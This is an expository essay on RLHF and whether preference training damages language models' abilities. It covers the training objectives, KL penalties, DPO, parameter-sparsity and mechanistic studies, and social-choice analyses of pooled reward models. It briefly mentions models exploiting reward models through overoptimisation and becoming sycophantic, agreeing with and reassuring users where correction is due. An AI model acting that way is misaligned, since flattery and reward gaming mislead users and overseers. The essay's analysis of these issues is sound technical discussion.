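# RLHF as parameter modification on pooled preferences, and whether it damages a model's abilities

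## The claim that RLHF damages core abilities, and the training it describes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and further training adjusts the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a program that continued text, into InstructGPT, a family of models that followed instructions. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), a paper otherwise critical of RLHF, notes that many people credit the method with the success of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

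Edward Y. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, writes in his booklet *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024; third edition 2025) that RLHF "can compromise core competencies through parameter modification based on aggregate feedback". The claim appears under the seventh aphorism, on checks and balances, where Chang contrasts RLHF with his own design, which he thinks could avoid this problem. In his design, some language models produce knowledge while separate components set ethical rules and judge how the rules apply to a case. According to the preface, the knowledge-producing models keep their parameters unchanged "to preserve performance integrity". Chang also objects that RLHF imposes "averaged constraints" which ignore individual situations and differences between cultures.

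The claim is only that RLHF "can" damage core abilities, so one documented case would make it true. The argument for moving ethics out of the model depends as much on the size and cause of any loss as on its existence, because there is much less reason to do it if the loss is small or engineers can easily prevent it.

### Parameters, base models and policies

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The largest of OpenAI's 2022 models had 175 billion of them. Chang's worry starts from the fact that these parameters are not separated into one group for facts and another for manners.

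Developers train a base model only to predict text, most of it from the internet. The model learns a great deal about the world, but it continues a question like any other text, and a list of further questions may be as probable a continuation as an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

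The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A language model's actions are its answers, so its policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters.

### One prompt through the three stages

Suppose a user's grandmother is dying, the family wants to keep the diagnosis from her, and the user asks whether to tell her. Answer A advises telling her because she has a right to know. Answer B advises first finding out how much she wants to know and talking to the family and the doctor. This case suits the dispute because *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) uses the concealment of a terminal diagnosis as an example of when "do not lie" needs interpretation.

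Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to prompts, and training adjusts the parameters to make such answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts. After SFT, a model will usually respond to the question about the grandmother with advice, where a base model might have continued the story. The fine-tuned model may still be about as likely to produce A as B.

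The second stage builds the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer changed to output a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model so that the gap between two answers' scores reflects the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of one point means about a 73 percent chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. If labellers mostly prefer answers like B to answers like A, B gets the higher score, and the score doesn't record who preferred A or why.

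Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Over many rounds, answers like B become common and answers like A become rare. OpenAI's team used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts without human labels. People's preferences had been collected earlier, and only the reward model scored the new answers.

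If this procedure is pushed hard enough, it finds answers that score well on the reward model but that people don't like. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples answers from the new policy, divides each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If A and B were the only possible answers and the SFT model gave each a probability of 50 percent, a shift to 90 percent for B would mean a divergence of about 0.37, and a shift to 99 percent about 0.64. The further the model moves from its SFT version, the more reward it needs to offset the penalty.

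The penalty restrains the model's behaviour on the training prompts. It does not keep any particular parameter fixed, and it does not directly protect skills that those prompts never require, such as translation from French.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes these three steps as the standard pipeline, but notes that in production developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

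By 2026, preference training is only one part of the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a field that grew from the core methods of RLHF into a broader set of techniques. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two of these alongside RLHF: rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewards that an AI judge assigns using a written list of criteria. AI models can also compare answers in place of human labellers. All of these methods change parameters, but they reward different things, so a loss or gain that researchers measure after one does not necessarily occur after another.

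### Four premises

Chang does not lay the argument out step by step. Put as premises, it comes to something like this:

1. RLHF alters parameters that also carry the model's knowledge.
2. What RLHF optimises is a pooled preference: the judgements of many people, fitted with one reward.
3. The model loses abilities as a result.
4. Keeping ethical evaluation in separate components avoids the loss.

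These can be true or false independently, and much of the confusion about the claim comes from treating support for one as support for all.

Ordinary RLHF almost certainly alters parameters that the model's knowledge depends on, because the same set of parameters produces every answer. But altering them need not remove an ability. A large network may do arithmetic equally well with many different parameter settings, and testing can show whether a given round of training has produced one of them.

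Pooling preferences is a separate issue from damaging abilities. A single reward might serve badly the families who would never tell the grandmother, yet leave the model's arithmetic and French unchanged. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues take roughly this position. They judge RLHF "woefully insufficient" for safety and ethics, partly because people understand words like "harmless" differently, but they say they do not question that it has improved models' performance in various ways. Conversely, a developer could train a model on one person's preferences and still damage its other abilities.

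A separate evaluation component that never changes the generating model's parameters cannot, by construction, make that model forget anything. The whole system can still lose abilities, because the component can block a correct answer or rewrite it into a worse one. And if RLHF turns out to do little damage to the model's abilities, separating evaluation would preserve little. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, about lost abilities, which is also the premise that most clearly needs measurement.

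### The evidence Chang offers for lost abilities

The booklet supports this claim with a single reference, to Chang's own work on the ethical components. Chang argues there, in the 2025 paper, that RLHF blurs a model's behavioural and knowledge components, so that changes to behaviour "inadvertently cause the loss of key knowledge parameters". No parameters are literally lost, since a model has as many after RLHF as before, but an ability that depended on their old values could disappear. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe, and it is a well-known problem in neural networks that learn one task after another.

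The 2025 paper cites two earlier works and the experience of users as evidence that such forgetting occurs under RLHF. The works are *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, by Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), and *Policy distillation*, by Rusu and colleagues (2015). Both are general work on neural networks, and neither measures what RLHF does to a language model. They make it reasonable to ask whether RLHF causes forgetting, but they don't show how much it causes. As the title of the 2017 paper suggests, engineers can also try to counteract forgetting.

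Chang mentions the users in only one sentence, reporting that optimising one task in ChatGPT made it worse at others. Chang does not identify the users, the tasks or the versions of ChatGPT, and again cites the papers from 2015 and 2017, which came out years before ChatGPT. In an earlier version of the argument, *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models*, Chang (2024) attributes the reported declines more directly to "RLHF modifications that altered (forgot) the optimal parameters for other tasks", again without a measurement.

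Users may well have noticed a real decline. But people outside OpenAI see only the finished service, which can also get worse at a task because the company switched models, changed the hidden instructions or added a filter. To attribute a decline to RLHF, someone has to run the same tests on the same model before and after RLHF. Chang's paper contains no such comparison; its experiments are on classifying and rewriting love letters.

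Later statements repeat the claim without adding data. Chang's slides for *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, the version of the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, list "catastrophic forgetting issues" among the limitations of RLHF. The interview *Multi-LLM Agent Collaborative Intelligence. Q&A with Edward Y. Chang, Author* includes the statement that building ethics into a model's weights "risks catastrophic forgetting and capability degradation".

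More recently, the emphasis has shifted to sycophancy. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, objects to preference training mainly because it can make models agree with and reassure users when they should correct them. This differs from forgetting because a sycophantic model may still have its knowledge and be doing what it was rewarded for, so a remedy for forgetting would not fix it.

A paper that Chang cites only as a reference for RLHF itself offers better evidence for the third premise. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with the original GPT-3 on public tests and found that scores fell during RLHF on several of them, including two tests of reading comprehension and one of translation from French into English. They called this loss of ability from training a model to behave as people want an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in greatly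 reduced the loss, and labellers liked the resulting answers just as well. So at least some of the damage Chang describes did occur in 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues removed much of it without taking ethical judgement out of the model.

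## How an RLHF update changes a model's parameters

Chang's first premise is that RLHF alters parameters that also carry a model's knowledge. This nearly follows from the description of the method, but "alters" could mean anything from a change in the fifth decimal place to large changes throughout the network.

### The objective and a single training step

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the goal of standard RLHF in one formula. Call the prompt x, an answer y, the reward model's score r(x, y), and the probability that a policy gives this answer π(y|x). Training looks for the policy π_θ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

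average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the average is over the training prompts and the model's own answers to them. The reference model π_ref is normally the SFT model, and its parameters stay fixed. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Lowering β gives the reward more influence and lets the new policy move further from the reference.

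The reward model scores a finished text, and calculus can't trace that score back through the random choice of words. Developers therefore use a policy gradient, which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, give in this form:

gradient = average of (R − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

R is the reward for the answer, after any penalty. The baseline b is a reference value, such as the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The last factor lists, for each parameter, how fast the answer's log probability changes as that parameter increases. The update moves the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the answer more probable if its reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

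The step moves every parameter that affects the answer's probability, whatever else that parameter does. A parameter that affects how likely the model is to write "ask her what she wants to know" may also affect its choice of a French verb. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) provides direct evidence of this sharing. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step. The models were learning mathematics from checkable answers, but the gradient has the same form when the reward comes from human preferences.

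### The policy at which training would stop

If a model could take on any probabilities at all, the best policy for this objective would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Take the question about the dying grandmother again, and suppose the SFT model has only three answers to it: A (tell her), B (first find out how much she wants to know) and a new one, C (leave the decision to the family). The reward model gives B one point and the others none.

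| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal probability, β = 1 | Ideal probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

With β at 1, the formula multiplies B's probability by e, or about 2.72, which gives 0.82. A and C stay at 0.50 and 0.20, and dividing all three by their sum of 1.52 gives the fourth column. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is e to the fourth power, about 55, and B's probability after the same division is about 0.96.

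Subtracting the penalty from each answer's reward, as developers commonly do, makes it easier to see why training would stop there. The penalised reward is r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). At the solution for β = 1, B's penalised reward is 1 − log(0.54/0.30), or about 0.42. A's reward from the reward model is 0, but A is now less likely than under the reference model, so its logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus of about 0.42. The same holds for C. Since no answer's penalised reward is above the average any more, the gradient is zero.

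A remains two and a half times as probable as C, because the reward model scored them equally. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its reward, so in the ideal case this training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. At low β, probability concentrates on B, which is one reason to expect less varied answers after RLHF.

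The formula matters for Chang's claim because it predicts no change where the reward model scores all answers equally. Suppose a prompt asks for a French translation and every candidate gets the same score. The multiplier is then equal for all of them, dividing by Z cancels it, and the ideal policy for that prompt matches the reference model exactly. Any damage to such abilities must therefore come from a reward that favours worse answers, or from the difference between the formula and a real network. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for many prompts, so training that changes its advice about the grandmother may also change its French.

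Software is another source of difference. Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly over all possible answers, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common ways of coding the estimate push the parameters in a direction that doesn't match the stated objective. In one version, the penalty's effect averages out to zero, so it doesn't restrain the model as the developer intended. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the example above, gives the correct gradient as long as the model trains on its own fresh answers. The researchers also trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. The runs with the correct gradient did better both on mathematics and on college-level science questions that the training hadn't covered. A badly implemented penalty may therefore cause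 some of the damage that seems to come from reinforcement learning.

### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same ideal policy but skips the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If a reward determines an ideal policy, one can also work out the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

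The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The standard model of human comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. The remaining score depends only on the model's own probabilities. In the example with β = 1, B's score is log(0.54/0.30), about 0.58, and A's is log(0.33/0.50), about −0.42. The difference is one point, the same as in the reward model's scores.

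Training then adjusts θ until these implied scores fit the labellers' choices. For each pair of answers, a step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the probability of the other, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO therefore changes shared parameters just as reinforcement learning does, but in practice it usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, which may be quite unlike what the model would write itself.

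### How many parameters change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and preference tuning left most parameters unchanged, even though almost every parameter receives a gradient. They compared public models from before and after a round of training, counting a parameter as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after SFT.

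The comparison covered seven training methods. DPO left 81 percent of parameters unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, and 95 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a base model, 86 percent stayed unchanged. DPO and related methods are the closest to RLHF in the comparison. No model in it closely matches InstructGPT, since the only one trained with PPO was trained on mathematics.

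The update changed nearly every parameter matrix to a similar degree, except the small normalisation layers, which barely changed. The changes within each matrix followed no simple pattern. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a low-rank change would amount to a few coordinated shifts. These changes had an average rank above 99 percent of the maximum.

That figure is less informative than it seems, though. Using a similar count, Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured a rank of 99.6 percent for pure random noise and 97 percent for a real SFT update. Other measures computed from the same matrices show that an update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so "almost full-rank" describes the tail fairly but leaves out the strong directions.

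To find out whether the unchanged parameters mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the starting model and repeated the training with those parameters frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for reasoning problems. Each new model was almost identical to the fully trained one. Within the same tolerance, 94 percent of parameters matched for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME, and all of them matched within 0.0001. Average test scores were slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The experiment shows what training did, but it does not yet provide a way to train with less computation, because the full training must be run first to identify which parameters to freeze.

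The share of parameters left unchanged depended on whether the training text resembled the model's own writing. SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself left about 91 percent of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent, so preference training can also change nearly all of them. The KL penalty does not seem to explain the unchanged parameters, since 69.8 percent stayed the same in a reinforcement learning run with the penalty and 68.8 percent in one without it.

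### Rounding, learning rates and optimisers

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities better than SFT because it updates far fewer parameters. If so, Chang's first premise would be true, but the parameter changes would do almost no harm. Later work casts doubt on the count of updated parameters.

Most of these models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a parameter has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a parameter of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would take more than twenty steps in the same direction to change the stored value. They found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit values were identical from one step to the next, even though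 nearly every parameter had received a gradient. That figure applies only to single steps. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters in which small movements add up, and some of these movements later change the 16-bit values.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the rounding explanation by repeating the training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed equally well, but their updates were no longer sparse. Altaf found the effect by accident. In a first round of fine-tuning with 16-bit storage, 77 to 98 percent of the parameters never changed, but after a switch to 32 bits, practically all of them did. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that training directly in 16 bits needs a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps, to make up for the updates lost to rounding.

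Rounding does not seem to explain the whole finding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged parameters in public models with a test designed for the 16-bit format, since a fixed tolerance can count too many or too few. After reinforcement learning on checkable problems, 36 to 92 percent of parameters were unchanged, against 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. The contrast with SFT remained, though at lower levels than in the earlier count. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as would be expected if rounding caused it. But Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that different teams had trained from one starting point with different data and methods. Training had changed many of the same parameters in these models, more than chance would produce. Their view, which seems right, is that reinforcement learning makes larger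 updates to some parts of a network than to others, and rounding then hides the smaller ones.

The number of parameters that change also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. Most developers use AdamW, which enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't do this, and trained models on mathematics, coding and puzzle-like tasks. Plain gradient descent changed between 0.02 and 0.46 percent of the parameters, compared with roughly 8 to 13 percent for AdamW, and test scores were about as good or better. The number of changed parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned, and presumably also to what it lost.

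### Where the behaviour changes

Researchers can also examine the premise by finding the parts of a model that produce one behaviour and checking how preference training changed them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model that was small by 2024 standards. Some layers of such a model consist of thousands of units called neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the model's running representation of the text, which makes some words more likely to come next. Lee and colleagues found vectors that promoted swear words and insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

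The vectors for insults were practically unchanged after training. Every group of parameters pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But small changes across the layers had shifted the model's internal representation, so it activated the insult vectors less strongly. Lee and colleagues describe the ability as bypassed, not removed, and they could bring the toxic output back by reactivating the vectors.

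Later the same year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that quieter toxic neurons explain only part of the improvement. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their post-DPO values. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons in these layers. About half of the neurons shifted towards toxicity and half away from it, and the shifts away had a slightly stronger effect.

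Both studies found that the parameters barely moved and that the vectors for toxic language stayed in place. Preference training therefore hid an ability without erasing it, which is milder than the loss of "key knowledge parameters" that Chang describes. But the change was spread over every neuron, so it also affects whatever else those neurons do. Neither experiment tested unrelated skills such as arithmetic, but both checked general text prediction on Wikipedia articles. The overlap between a model's continuations and the real ones changed little. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose in all four of Yang and colleagues' models after this training. It rose by about 7 percent in GPT-2 medium and about 70 percent in Gemma 2 2B, and it roughly doubled in Llama 3.1 8B.

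Researchers can also compare what the models write instead of examining their internals. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models with about 7 billion parameters answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. For Llama-2-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while words that carried the facts of an answer mostly stayed the same. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge comes from the base model and that the later training mainly teaches it to write like an assistant.

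This is decent evidence that the knowledge survives, but it is easy to overrate. Of the three pairs of models compared, only Llama-2 and its chat version involved RLHF, and the chat version had also gone through SFT first, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The base model also predicted each token from the chat model's preceding text. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", a base model will readily continue the refusal, and the token that decided the refusal counts no more than any other. Because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, a model could match its base on 95 percent of tokens and still be noticeably worse at arithmetic.

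### Small changes and large effects

All of these studies measure how much changed, in parameters or in tokens, which is only loosely related to whether the model lost any abilities. In one experiment, Altaf added random numbers to a model's parameters, scaled so that the total change was as large as that from real post-training. The effective rank of the parameter matrices, which other researchers had taken as a sign that post-training is superficial, hardly changed, but accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 60 percent to 5 percent.

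Changing very few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, updating only the 0.1 percent of parameters to which its answers were most sensitive. The model improved 85 percent as much as it did with full training. If changing so few parameters can produce most of the improvement, it could in principle also damage an existing ability.

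In a controlled experiment with a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well several measures of parameter change predicted forgetting. The network sometimes forgot nothing after a large change and sometimes forgot after a small one. The KL divergence between the old and new policies was a much better predictor.

So Chang's first premise is true, as it would be of any further training that adjusts the whole network, including training on more French. It implies that RLHF could damage a model's abilities but doesn't prove that it did, and the sparsity of the updates doesn't rule out damage.

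## How many people's preferences become one reward

Chang's second premise is that RLHF optimises a pooled preference. Whether "averaged constraints" fairly describes the result depends on what happens to disagreement when a developer fits a reward model.

### One score per answer

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a person prefers y to z is

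σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable, which means making this loss as small as possible:

loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

If B is one point ahead of A, each labeller who picks B contributes 0.31 to the average loss, and each who picks A contributes 1.31. If 60 percent of labellers pick B, the average loss is smallest when B leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

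Such a score doesn't record who preferred what. Two very different populations could produce that 60 to 40 split and the same fitted gap of 0.41 points. Everybody might be torn and pick B slightly more often than A, or 60 percent might be certain of B and 40 percent just as certain of A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". It includes the labeller's identity and instructions. For example, in some comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, raters looked for helpfulness, and in others they looked for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture has no input that distinguishes them.

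The roughly 40 contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. That would happen if every pair of answers split them about 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from settled differences of opinion. Several labels for the same pair would help to separate the two, but most comparisons had only one labeller, which is the usual practice according to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

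Reward models trained on pooled preferences could also predict the choices of contractors outside the pool. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the new group's choices, against 72.4 percent for the labellers they had trained on. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues say their training procedure fits the language model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

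### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one score per answer to many people's preferences ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

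*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best fit, no small change to any one answer's score reduces the loss. Calculus shows that this happens only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often on average must get a higher score.

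For example, suppose 60 percent of people rank the answers to the question about the dying grandmother, from best to worst, as A (tell her), B (first find out how much she wants to know), C (leave it to the family), and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
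| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A's two win rates add up to 1.2, B's to 1.4 (0.4 against A and 1.0 against C), and C's to 0.4. With C's score set to zero, the best fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward therefore favours B, and the fitted model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

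Reinforcement learning then enlarges the difference. If the SFT model gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 1 gives B 51 percent and A 38 percent. With a coefficient of 0.25, B gets 77 percent and A 23 percent.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example, with five people choosing among colours, and treats the result as counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with strong but narrower support. Nobody ranks B last, and B seems a reasonable answer for a chatbot to give to a question like this one. The usual criticism is that the same tendency rewards bland answers to other questions.

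More seriously, the winner depends on things other than people's opinions of A and B. A wins if C is left out of the comparisons. A also wins if the model writes four nearly identical versions of it and people choose evenly among them, because each version then has an average win rate of 54 percent, compared with 52 percent for B. Labellers can also manipulate the result, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If A's supporters falsely rank B last, B's total falls to 0.8 and A comes first.

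Pooling preferences also discards how strongly people hold them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

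*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains why this happens. If 70 percent of people rate an answer at +1, 30 percent rate it at −10, and everyone rates the alternative at zero, the answer's average value is −2.3. But the majority choose it about 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never do, so it wins 51 percent of comparisons and gets a positive score. If the minority disliked the answer more, the data would hardly change, because they already reject it almost every time. Chang's word "averaged" is therefore accurate for win rates, but the reward can be far from the average of what people want.

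### Axioms and worst cases

Voting theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward fitting against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores reproduce that ranking.

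The grandmother example already breaks the majority condition, since the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. The Borda count never breaks Pareto optimality. But the Borda result assumes that each answer can be scored independently, while a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, both conditions can fail for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses.

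*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a reward fitted to pooled preferences can reverse a preference that every labeller shares. Suppose each answer has two numerical features. One group of labellers prefers answers whose features have a high sum, and another prefers answers whose first feature is low. The groups disagree about most pairs, and with the right mix of the two, the best-fitting reward rises with the first feature and barely depends on the second. Both groups prefer an answer at (−0.01, 0.02) to one at (0, 0), but this reward scores the answer at (0, 0) higher. The two answers are so similar that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the total loss, so the disputed pairs determine the fit.

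Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. For weighted sums, they could restore it under some idealised assumptions by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in feature space. All of these failures occur in cases that the researchers constructed, and the proofs don't establish how often similar failures occur in practice. Developers usually train the features together with the final score, which gives a reward model more freedom than Ge and colleagues allowed.

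Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much satisfaction pooling can cost. In their model, each user values every answer at some utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(z))). The number s measures how closely choices follow utilities. At s = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time. The distortion of a training method is

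distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible.

No method can achieve a distortion of 1 if it gets only one comparison per user, because two populations can make identical choices while differing in average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that every such method has a distortion of at least about s/2, or 2.5 at s = 5. Without a limit on the KL divergence, RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly s and at most something proportional to s². With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in s, or become arbitrarily large if the two answers in a comparison are not sampled independently. DPO does no better in their analysis.

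An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays at about s/2 throughout. It trains a policy to do as well as possible in comparisons against the rival policy that is hardest to beat, rather than fitting a score. Without a KL limit, it would settle on A in the grandmother example.

### Two defences of standard RLHF

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model tends to give. If the two match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, it also grows with the size of the mismatch. The analysis assumes that developers clip the reward, which means capping extreme values. In a plain-language summary of the paper, the researchers conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break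 down just because users differ.

This is fairly reassuring about InstructGPT. Most of the answers its labellers compared came from SFT models, and the reference model was also an SFT model, so the mismatch was probably modest. It is less reassuring when a developer trains one model on comparisons of another model's answers. And even a distortion proportional to s can be a substantial loss.

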